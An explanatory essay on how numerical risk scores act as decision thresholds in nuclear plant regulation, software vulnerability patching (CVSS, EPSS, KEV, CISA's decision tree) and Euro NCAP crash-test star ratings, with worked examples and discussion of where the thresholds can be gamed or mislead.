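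Take an invented plant that loses its normal cooling once a year (an unrealistically bad plant, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). Two backup pumps can then cool the core, and either is enough, but both draw from the same tank. Each pump fails with probability 0.01, and the tank fails with probability 0.00001. The event tree branches once, on whether backup cooling works. In the fault tree, an OR gate joins the tank's failure to an AND gate for the two pumps. Writing a and b for the pumps and c for the tank:

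risk = a × b + c = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.00011

This is one damaged core in about 9,100 years. (The sum counts the case where everything fails twice, but that case has a chance of only one in a billion.)

The two terms correspond to the two *minimal cut sets*, which are the failure of both pumps and the failure of the tank. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page from a reliability-software manual, defines a cut set as a set of basic faults that together cause the failure at the top of the tree. A cut set is minimal if removing any one fault leaves a set that no longer causes that failure. A real plant model can have many thousands of minimal cut sets.

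### Four measures of importance

Let R be the present risk, R₁ the risk if a given part has failed, and R₀ the risk if that part never fails. The *Birnbaum measure* is R₁ − R₀. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing the part. In a model this simple, it equals (R − R₀)/R, the share of the risk that would be removed if the part never failed. *Risk reduction worth* is R/R₀, the factor by which the risk would fall if the part never failed, and *risk achievement worth* is R₁/R, the factor by which the risk would rise if the part failed.

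| Measure | Formula | Pump A | Tank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birnbaum | R₁ − R₀ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Fussell-Vesely | (R − R₀) / R | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R₀ | 11 | 1.1 |
| Risk achievement worth | R₁ / R | 91 | about 9,090 |

Pump B has the same values as pump A. The pumps offer more room for improvement, since a perfect pump would remove 91% of the risk and a perfect tank only 9%. But it is more important to keep the tank from failing, because losing it means losing the core, while the plant can survive the loss of one pump if the other works. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined the two "worth" measures in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. They recommended risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding where maintenance and reliability work matter most.

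Neither measure describes the changes that an owner usually makes, however. Hardly any repair makes a part perfect, and most neglect makes a part somewhat worse without destroying it. Smaller changes can reverse the advice:

| Change | New risk | Compared with 0.00011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump A fails a tenth as often | 0.00002 | 82% lower |
| Tank fails a tenth as often | 0.000101 | 8% lower |
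| Pump A fails ten times as often | 0.00101 | 9.2 times as high |
| Tank fails ten times as often | 0.0002 | 1.8 times as high |
| Pump A has certainly failed | 0.01001 | 91 times as high |
| Tank has certainly failed | 1 | about 9,090 times as high |

If poor maintenance made either part fail ten times as often, the pump would add more risk than the tank. The tank's risk achievement worth is so high because the measure raises its probability of failure from 0.00001 to 1, a hundred-thousandfold increase. That is the right comparison when someone proposes draining the tank for repairs while the reactor runs, but a poor one for assessing slow wear.

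As Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) note in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, risk reduction worth equals 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance), so the two measures carry the same information. Analysts therefore often pair just one of them with risk achievement worth. Laitonen and Niemelä compare that pair with another, the Birnbaum measure and a part's failure probability. The second pair is easier to use for planning, because multiplying the Birnbaum measure by the change in the part's failure probability gives the change in risk. Pump A has a Birnbaum measure of 0.01, so lowering its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.006 reduces risk by 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00004.

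This works for one part at a time. If either pump A or pump B fails twice as often, the risk rises by 0.0001. If both do, it rises by 0.0003, not 0.0002, because each pump's importance depends on how often the other fails. The ratios also change with the plant's total risk. If pump A fails a tenth as often, its risk achievement worth rises from 91 to about 500, although the risk without pump A is unchanged. An owner who aimed to lower risk achievement worth would count this improvement as a setback.

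### How the regulator uses the numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk models mostly to decide whether a plant may make a change, such as testing a valve less often or keeping a pump out of service for longer. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), gives the thresholds for changes that need NRC approval.

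| Effect on core damage frequency, per reactor per year | NRC's response |
| --- | --- |
| A clear decrease | The change passes this test |
| An increase below 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | NRC will consider it without a figure for the total |
| An increase from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | NRC will consider it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| An increase above 10⁻⁵ | NRC would not normally consider it |

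The thresholds for large early releases are ten times lower, and a change has to meet both sets. Even for the smallest increases, NRC wants the owner to look for ways to lower the plant's total if there are signs that it is well above 10⁻⁴.

Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to test pump A less often, which would raise its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0104 and add 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the plant's risk. NRC would turn down the request because the plant's total risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. But if the owner first halves pump B's failure probability, the total falls to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the same change to pump A adds only 2 × 10⁻⁶, so NRC would consider it. The threshold gives the owner a reason to make a real improvement, provided that pump B's new figure reflects better performance rather than a more generous estimate.

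Passing the numerical test is only one of five conditions. The change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), keep adequate safety margins, and preserve *defence in depth*, which means several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. The owner must also monitor the change's effects. NRC calls this "risk-informed" decision-making, as distinct from "risk-based" decision-making, in which the calculated number alone would decide. A 1995 policy statement by the commission called for more use of risk models, but as a complement to its older *deterministic* rules. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that deterministic rules assess safety without considering how probable an event is. They might require a plant to withstand the break of a large pipe,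 however rarely such pipes break.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 also addresses some of the problems with a gate. NRC calls the lines between its regions "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more closely as its numbers approach a line. An owner therefore gains less by lowering an estimate from just above a threshold to just below it than under a strict cutoff. Owners could also split one large relaxation into several small ones, so NRC expects the risk model to include earlier changes and has guidance on tracking their cumulative effect. NRC is stricter where owners approve their own changes under an agreed process. If their numbers exceed the guidelines, these owners may not treat the guidelines as met, but they can bring the case to NRC.

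Inspectors use a similar scale for problems they find at plants. Since 2000 NRC has given each finding a colour. For findings about reactor equipment, the colour usually depends on how much the deficiency raised core damage frequency, averaged over a year. Green means an increase below 10⁻⁶, white means 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red means anything higher. Findings rated white or worse lead to extra inspections. In the invented plant, an hour without pump A would add about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to the year's risk, just enough for white, and a day would add 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is yellow. Inspectors also give colours to findings about security or emergency planning, but they mostly use decision charts because the risk model doesn't include problems such as a badly written evacuation plan.

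Importance measures are also used to decide which equipment needs special treatment, such as stricter quality checks and more testing. The measures are less closely linked to plant safety in this use. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, from an NRC advisory committee, points out that people sort equipment into importance categories and choose requirements for each category without quantifying how those requirements affect core damage frequency. Regulatory Guide 1.174 warns that rankings apply to single contributors, not to combinations, and "are not necessarily related to the risk changes" that result from altering those contributors. For example, a hundred minor valves can each look unimportant, yet relaxing the testing of all of them may add considerable risk. NRC's preferred method is to rerun the whole model with the proposed change included.

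NRC is giving these calculations a larger role. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, a new and voluntary route to a reactor licence that makes risk assessment central to classifying equipment and to emergency and security planning. Under the older routes, risk assessment was largely a complement, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. In July 2026 NRC proposed a larger set of changes in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Plant owners can already make some changes without asking NRC first if these cause no "more than minimal increase" in certain risks, and the proposal would let owners use quantitative risk results to show this. An owner's calculation could then help determine whether NRC reviews a change in advance. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission aims to consider a final version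 around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Common causes, operators and uncertain inputs

Multiplying the two pumps' probabilities assumes they fail independently. A bad batch of bearings, a flood or a technician who makes the same mistake on both could disable both pumps, much as one false assumption can invalidate several claims in a written argument about an AI model. Engineers call this *common-cause failure* and model it explicitly. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. The chance of losing both is then 0.0005 from the common cause plus 0.0095 × 0.0095 from separate causes. This makes the plant's total risk 0.0006, more than five times the original estimate.

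Including the common cause also changes the advice. In the original model, making pump A fail a tenth as often cut the risk by 82%. If the owner now cuts pump A's separate failures to a tenth and leaves the common cause alone, the risk falls by only 14%. Replacing one pump with a different make, or moving it to another building, would probably reduce the risk more. The NRC asks owners to check how sensitive their rankings are to common-cause estimates, because these can make a component look more or less important. The data behind the estimates are thin because good plants rarely lose several pumps at once, so analysts have to pool records from many plants and decide which past events could happen at theirs.

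Estimates of what operators will do can have just as large an effect. Suppose that when both pumps fail, the crew can connect a fire engine, and the analysts give this a 99% chance of success. The fire engine doesn't help if the tank fails. The contribution from the pumps then drops from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The tank now accounts for 91% of the risk and the pumps for 9%, the reverse of the original result, even though the pumps and tank are unchanged. NRC acknowledges that such success rates are partly subjective and that very high ones can lower the ranking of equipment. It suggests running the model without any of these recovery actions to see which rankings depend on them.

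Even the measured inputs are uncertain, and the uncertainty can raise the average risk. If the two pumps are the same model, they share one unknown failure probability. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018, so that its average is still 0.01. The chance that both pumps fail is then the average of 0.002² and 0.018², which is 0.000164, instead of 0.01², which is 0.0001. This happens even if the pumps don't affect each other, because the analysts don't know whether both pumps are good or both are bad. NRC expects owners to account for this effect unless they can show that it doesn't matter to the decision, and NRC compares the resulting average with its thresholds.

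Uncertainty about the structure of the model is harder to express as a range. Analysts may disagree about how a seal behaves when it loses cooling, or how to represent a confused operator. For these questions, the NRC asks for sensitivity studies, in which analysts rerun the calculation with reasonable alternative assumptions and check that the result generally stays in the same region. Judging a change is somewhat easier than judging a whole plant, because only the affected part of the model has to be right.

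The Reactor Safety Study, the first large study of this kind, also produced a useful ranking of dangers even though its totals deserved little confidence. NRC published it in 1975, and in 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainties. But the study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk. In 1979 both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators made a small loss of coolant much worse by cutting back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

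### What the models leave out

A risk model can include only the scenarios that someone thought of and had a way to analyse. The NRC calls the resulting doubt *completeness uncertainty* and accepts that its size is difficult or impossible to determine. For example, the NRC notes that analysts can't yet explicitly calculate how an organisation's performance affects plant risk.

In 2001 NRC staff suspected that parts in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were cracking, but they allowed the plant to run until February 2002, partly because of a risk estimate. Workers then discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. For years the owner had missed signs of the leak or put off dealing with them. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the risk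 estimate had been flawed and too low, and that even so it was above the level NRC generally accepted. The problem was therefore both the error in the model and the decision to let the plant run despite an estimate that was already too high.

The Fukushima accident damaged confidence in the estimates more. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its backup generators and much of its electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. Risk assessments of Japanese plants had dealt mainly with failures that begin inside the plant, so they largely omitted the most important scenario. The flood was also a common cause of equipment failures at several reactors at once, which few models covered because analysts usually modelled one reactor at a time.

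Some critics compared the predictions with the accident record. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with core-melt accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident in roughly 4,800 reactor-years, or one melted core in 2,900 if each Fukushima reactor counts separately. Because there were only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 1,700 to one in 23,000. The interval includes one in 10,000 but not one in 100,000, and many plant models give figures closer to one in 100,000.

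Defenders of the models reply that a world average is a poor test of an estimate for a particular plant. Western regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's reactor design, and the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause. Defenders can also argue that Fukushima was a failure to use the method fully, since analysts can treat a tsunami as an initiating event. TEPCO, which owned the plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but had not strengthened the plant's defences in response. This argument defends the method well but is weaker support for the totals, because the owner of another plant may also have left something out.

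In 2012 NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power from any extreme natural event, using portable pumps and generators, and told owners to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards. This response did not depend on the list being right. Defence in depth and the limit on risk increases serve a similar purpose. NRC says it could have designed a more generous policy for changes that increase risk, but chose a stricter one because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

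### Whether plants became safer

Core damage is too rare for accident counts to show whether risk models helped. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-melt accident. The chance of that would be about 64% if the true rate were one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, and about 96% if it were one per 100,000. The number of accidents could easily be the same whether or not safety had improved tenfold.

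More common events give better evidence. Unplanned automatic shutdowns and serious equipment problems at American plants fell steeply from the 1980s onwards, while owners were building and using risk models. But much of the fall came before NRC first issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, in July 1998 according to NRC's list of guides. The risk-informed decisions that followed the guide can't explain that earlier fall, though plants' own earlier use of risk models might explain some of it.

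There are several other explanations. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required changes to equipment, control rooms and operator training, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. Crews also gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. Owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not worsened, and had improved on some measures, after about half of America's reactors were sold to companies that sold power at market prices. Ownership and incentives may therefore have contributed, whatever effect the risk models had.

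Falling estimates of core damage frequency are weaker evidence of improved safety than they appear, because an analyst can lower an estimate just by replacing a cautious assumption with a realistic one.

The most direct evidence comes from changes that plant owners made because of a model's results. In 1988 the NRC asked the owners of every plant to look for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and nearly all of them used probabilistic risk assessment. They found plant-specific problems, such as several supposedly separate safety systems that relied on a single support system, and many responded by adding procedures or backup equipment. Engineers can inspect and test these fixes without relying on the model, but they can only calculate how much each one lowered the chance of a meltdown.

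## Software vulnerability scores used as patching rules

A nuclear risk model describes one plant, but the same software flaw can be present in thousands of organisations at once, and few of them have time to study it. So the software's maker or a public database scores the flaw once, and everyone reuses the score. Many organisations turn the score into a patching rule, such as requiring staff to fix anything above 7 within a month. The shared score can't reflect how each organisation has set up its systems, although the set-up is often the easiest thing for that organisation to change.

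### How a flaw gets its score

The most widely used score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An association of security teams called FIRST maintains it. The inputs to the score, called metrics, are sorted into groups. In FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the *base* metrics cover properties that are intrinsic to the flaw and constant over time, and they assume a reasonable worst case for the damage. *Temporal* metrics, renamed *threat* metrics in version 4.0, cover facts that change, such as whether working attack code exists. *Environmental* metrics let an organisation adjust the score for its own systems. Databases usually publish only the base score.

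Four base metrics describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). Three more describe the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each possible answer has a fixed weight. In version 3.1 the score is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

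exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

An eighth metric, *scope*, records whether an attack can spread beyond the flawed component. If it can, the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* page uses a different impact equation and multiplies the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores by 1.08. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

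A flaw scores 9.8, which is "critical", if anyone on the internet can easily exploit it to gain full control without a password or a user's help. High impact has a weight of 0.56, so the impact part is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker instead needs access to the machine itself, the first 0.85 becomes 0.55 and the score falls to 8.4.

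| Where the attacker must be | Weight | Exploitability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| On the same local network | 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| On the machine, for example logged in | 0.55 | 2.52 | 8.4 |
| Physically at the machine | 0.20 | 0.91 | 6.8 |

Going from the first row to the third could cut the number of possible attackers from billions to a few dozen, yet the score falls by only 1.4 because the formula adds exploitability to impact instead of multiplying them. Impact therefore contributes 5.87 however restricted access is. Even with all four exploitability metrics at their hardest settings, the score is still 6.0.

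The temporal metrics don't lower the score much either. The 9.8 falls only to 7.8 when there is an official patch, an unconfirmed report and no known attack code. The official patch alone lowers it to 9.4, and that reduction applies from the day the software maker publishes the patch, even to organisations that haven't installed it.

### The payment card threshold

Companies that handle payment cards have to pass a security scan from outside their network at least every three months. According to PCI SSC, the card industry's standards council, a scan generally passes only if it finds no flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. Qualys' *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status* explains that the pass/fail decision uses the base score and that failure at 4.0 or above is automatic, with a few exceptions. Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* gives the order of sources in which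 the scanning firm must look up the score, starting with the national database's version 3.1 score.

Suppose an online shop has the 9.8 flaw and no patch exists yet. The shop changes its settings so that only someone logged in on the server can reach the vulnerable function. This reduces the shop's exposure, and its own environmental score falls to 8.4. But the scanner may still recognise the software version from outside and report the flaw, and the base score in the database is still 9.8. Even if the gate used the shop's own score, that score would still be more than twice the threshold.

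If the shop blocks the whole service from the internet, the scanner can't find the flaw and the scan passes. The gate therefore rewards the shop for reducing exposure, but only if the service is completely hidden from the scanner. The shop gets no credit for partial measures, such as moving card data off the server. The shop can dispute the result and ask the scanning firm to accept a compensating control, in which case a person's judgement replaces the score.

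One advantage of the rule is that a company can't argue its own score down, because somebody else sets it. The council has also adjusted the rule to suit its goal of protecting card data. Under PCI SSC's *How would an identified Denial of Service (DoS) vulnerability affect a company's ability to pass*, scanners must not fail a system for a flaw that affects only availability. A system can therefore pass with a flaw that lets anyone on the internet crash the server, which scores 7.5, but fail for one that leaks a little information, which scores 5.3. For scans inside a company's network, CVSS is optional according to Tevora's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Vulnerability Scanning*, and the company may build its own scoring to suit its circumstances. That scoring can take mitigations into account, but the company also supplies the inputs.

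### Criticism of the formula, and version 4.0

*Understanding CVSS v3.1* explains that the committee behind CVSS sorted real flaws into severity groups, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched the groups. The constants 6.42 and 8.22 come from that fitting and don't measure anything themselves. In 2018 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that nobody had justified the formula, either formally or with data, partly because it does arithmetic on ranks, as the old risk priority number did. They also objected that organisations treat severity scores as if they measured risk, and that people who score the same flaw often disagree. In a survey they cited, more than half of the respondents were not consistently within a four-point range.

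Spring later helped to test the formula with Mell and other colleagues. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* compared its scores with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. A draft of the study, *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, found that the scores differed from those of a system that fully agreed with the experts by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula is therefore a fair summary of its maintainers' opinions about severity. This answers the charge that the constants are arbitrary, but those opinions are not evidence about which flaws attackers use.

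CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023, dropped the formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and assigned scores based on the resulting order, with small adjustments within each set. The car industry made a similar change when it replaced a product of ranks with the action priority table. FIRST also replaced the scope metric, which people had applied inconsistently, with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. The existence of a patch no longer lowers the score.

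The new version is also meant to discourage people from relying on the base score alone. Its scores are labelled with the groups of metrics used to calculate them. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, the threat and environmental metrics default to their most severe values, so an organisation that doesn't fill them in gets roughly the worst case. These changes don't affect the card scans yet, because the order of sources in Praetorian's documentation doesn't include version 4.0.

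### Whether attackers use the flaws with high scores

However it was derived, the score could still be a good patching rule if attackers mostly used high-scoring flaws. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested this with a case-control study, the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Researchers start with cases (patients with cancer, or here flaws that attackers have exploited) and look back to see whether a suspected risk factor was more common among them than among similar controls.

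An earlier version of the work, Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, gives the data in detail. The cases were 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had found in real attacks, and the national database held 49,599 flaws in all. The last column below follows from their counts:

| CVSS score | Flaws in the database | Exploited flaws | Share exploited |
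| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Between 6 and 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

In these raw counts, a flaw in the top group was about seven times as likely to have been exploited as one in the bottom group. But if a team fixed only the top group, 91% of its fixes would be for flaws that Symantec never saw in an attack, and it would still miss more than half of the exploited ones. Fixing every flaw scored 6 or higher would address 79% of the exploited flaws, but it would also mean fixing 56% of the others.

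The raw counts could mislead, because the database includes old or rare software in which Symantec might not notice attacks. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew random samples of flaws that resembled the exploited ones and repeated the comparison. They found that patching by score alone would reduce risk by only 3%. Considering published attack code, or attack tools for sale on the black market, could raise this to as much as 60%. Symantec's records included 76% of the flaws that black-market tools used, compared with 4% of those that had only published attack code. They concluded in the 2014 article that fixing flaws because of their high scores was no better than choosing at random.

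That conclusion is probably too harsh. Allodi and Massacci matched their samples partly on components of CVSS itself, which removes some of the score's power to predict. Symantec's records also left out hackers' direct attacks on particular companies, and the study used version 2 of CVSS. Still, even the raw counts show that the score is a weak guide to which flaws attackers will use.

### Forecasts and records of attacks

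FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily forecast of the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The forecast comes from a statistical model trained on past attacks to predict exploitation from features such as published attack code, the software's maker and the flaw's age. Unlike CVSS scores, EPSS values can be checked against later attacks. If the forecasts are good, then within 30 days attackers should try to exploit about one in ten of the flaws with a value of 10%.

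FIRST compared the two scores as patching rules, using about 139,000 flaws and the attacks that its data partners recorded in October 2023:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixes that were for attacked flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

Using EPSS covers fewer of the attacked flaws but needs about a twentieth of the work. An organisation could lower the cutoff to cover more of them. These figures come from the system's own developers, whose sensors detect widespread attacks more readily than a quiet attack on one target. EPSS also predicts attacks anywhere in the world, so a flaw keeps its value of 90% even for a company that has switched off the software and is in little danger from it.

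The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA created in November 2021, lists only flaws that attackers have already started to use. Federal agencies had to fix these flaws by set deadlines, according to Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching*. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, less than 1% of all published flaws. The list is short enough to act on, but it doesn't predict which flaws attackers will use next.

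People can still disagree about what counts as exploitation. In October 2026 CISA added two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Three days earlier the security company CrowdStrike had reported seeing tests, probes and failed attempts but no successful attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. Waiting for a confirmed successful attack before adding a flaw would make entries more certain but leave defenders less time.

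Listing a flaw doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. CISA can't give orders to private companies, and its 2021 rules required federal agencies to report progress but didn't penalise them for missing deadlines, as SecurityWeek notes.

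### A decision tree that ends in a deadline

In 2019 Spring and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to scores. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action, such as fixing it immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Like the car industry's table, the tree needs no arithmetic on ranks, and anyone can see and dispute the action its designers chose for each combination of answers.

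A tree of this kind now sets the patching deadlines for US civilian agencies. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It revoked two earlier directives, ExecutiveGov reports. One of them, from 2019, had set deadlines for internet-facing systems by severity, with 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones. The other was the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue. CVSS scores play no part in the new deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) uses four inputs: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives partial or total control. The 16 combinations appear in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from Carnegie Mellon's centre for coordinating responses to software flaws. They fit into eight rows:

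| In KEV | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
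| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

Ending a system's exposure can extend the deadline from 3 days to 60 or leave it unchanged, depending on the other three answers.

Agencies must meet these deadlines for every flaw from 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory by the same date. CISA was already setting deadlines for newly listed flaws this way in October. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reports a three-day deadline for both a Cisco flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and a medium-severity flaw in Ahsay's backup software.

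CISA's deadlines for two flaws in the Ivanti Connect Secure remote-access product, listed at the end of October, differ more from CVSS. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes one flaw that lets a user already on the device gain more privileges and another that lets remote users upload files. CVSS gives a lower weight to attacks that require local access, but agencies had to fix the local flaw by 2 November and look for signs of a break-in, while they had until 13 November to fix the remote one. The table produces those deadlines if the local flaw gives total control and the other only partial control. Attackers had combined the two flaws with a third that bypassed the login, so the need for local access did little to stop them. Scoring each flaw on its own does not account for such combinations, much as multiplying separate probabilities does not account for failures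 that tend to occur together.

The forensic check matters because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. It may also be the hardest part of the directive to carry out. Tenable, which sells scanning software, says most exploited flaws give attackers total control and agencies should treat these checks as routine. In the Ivanti case, the attackers evaded Ivanti's own tool for detecting tampering, so a clean result didn't rule out a break-in.

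It is too early to say whether the new deadlines prevent more break-ins than the old ones. The published figures measure workload. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

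### The input that an agency controls

Three of the four inputs describe the flaw, and an agency can't change them. CISA says it publishes the answers for every flaw, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found answers to the two questions about automation and control for only 45.8% of flaws. His company, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers. Otherwise, agencies must judge the remaining flaws themselves. An agency that does so has a reason to decide that an attack can't be automated, because for an exposed system with an unlisted flaw that gives total control, that answer extends the deadline from 3 days to 14.

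Exposure is the input that depends on the agency's own systems. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out that taking a system off the internet can change the required deadline. Doing so changes the deadline in six of the eight rows above. The online shop got no credit for its partial fix under the card industry's rule, but an agency that removes a vulnerable server from public reach may get weeks to test a patch properly. The agency therefore has a reason to take a step that plausibly makes attacks less likely.

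An agency could also get the longer deadline by wrongly recording a system as unexposed. The directive makes this harder by requiring agencies to keep allowing CISA's scans and to attest every quarter to which of their internet addresses and domain names are exposed. An outsider can test whether a system is exposed by trying to connect to it, which is much easier than checking how many attacks a monitor missed. But the scans can't find addresses an agency has forgotten it owns.

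Even an honest "no" can overstate how well a system is protected. Agencies often take a system off the public internet by putting it behind a remote-access device such as the Ivanti product. Attackers who broke into that product looked for administrators' passwords and disk recovery keys, apparently to move on to other machines. An agency might have been leaving a flaw on one of those machines until the next major upgrade. The longer deadline is therefore reasonable only while the device in front is secure, but the decision tree rates each system separately.

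The federal tree also leaves out much of what an agency can do to limit harm. A server with medical records gets the same deadline as one with a canteen menu if the answers to the four questions match. Moving the records elsewhere or monitoring the server more closely doesn't change the deadline. Carnegie Mellon's own tree for organisations that run software includes the effect on people's safety and on the organisation's work, and the environmental metrics in CVSS cover some of the same factors. But organisations judge these factors for themselves, and CISA would find them much harder to check from outside than exposure.

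## Car crash-test ratings

An outsider can check how well a car protects its driver by buying one and crashing it. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, both do this. Neither can keep a car off the market. Governments control that through legal approval, which even an unrated car needs, as EVKX's *Crash testing and safety ratings* explains. The ratings mostly just provide information, but manufacturers design cars to score well because buyers pay attention to them.

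### How Euro NCAP awards its stars

Since the start of 2026 Euro NCAP has scored cars in four stages. Safe Driving covers features such as driver monitoring and speed assistance, and Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and lane keeping. Crash Protection is about injuries to people inside the car and to pedestrians and cyclists it hits. Post-Crash Safety is about how quickly rescuers can be called and get people out. The test points within a stage add up to a maximum of 100, but the stages don't add up to the star rating. To get a given number of stars, a car has to reach a minimum in every stage, which Euro NCAP calls the "worst score principle" in its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026). These are the minimums for five stars:

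| Stage | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Driving | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Crash Avoidance | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash Protection | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Post-Crash Safety | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For each star lost, all the minimums drop by 10 points. Euro NCAP also weights the stages 20, 20, 50 and 10, but uses these weights only to pick the best car in each class at the end of the year. A car with full marks in three stages and zero for Safe Driving would average 80% with those weights, but it gets no stars under the star rule.

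The Škoda Peaq, an electric SUV, scored 94% for Crash Protection in November 2026, the highest result so far under the new rules, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026). It scored lower for Safe Driving (65%) and Crash Avoidance (78%), according to 24 Chasa's *9 коли са отличници в последните краш тестове*. These scores earned it five stars in 2026 but would earn four in 2027, even if its Crash Protection score were perfect.

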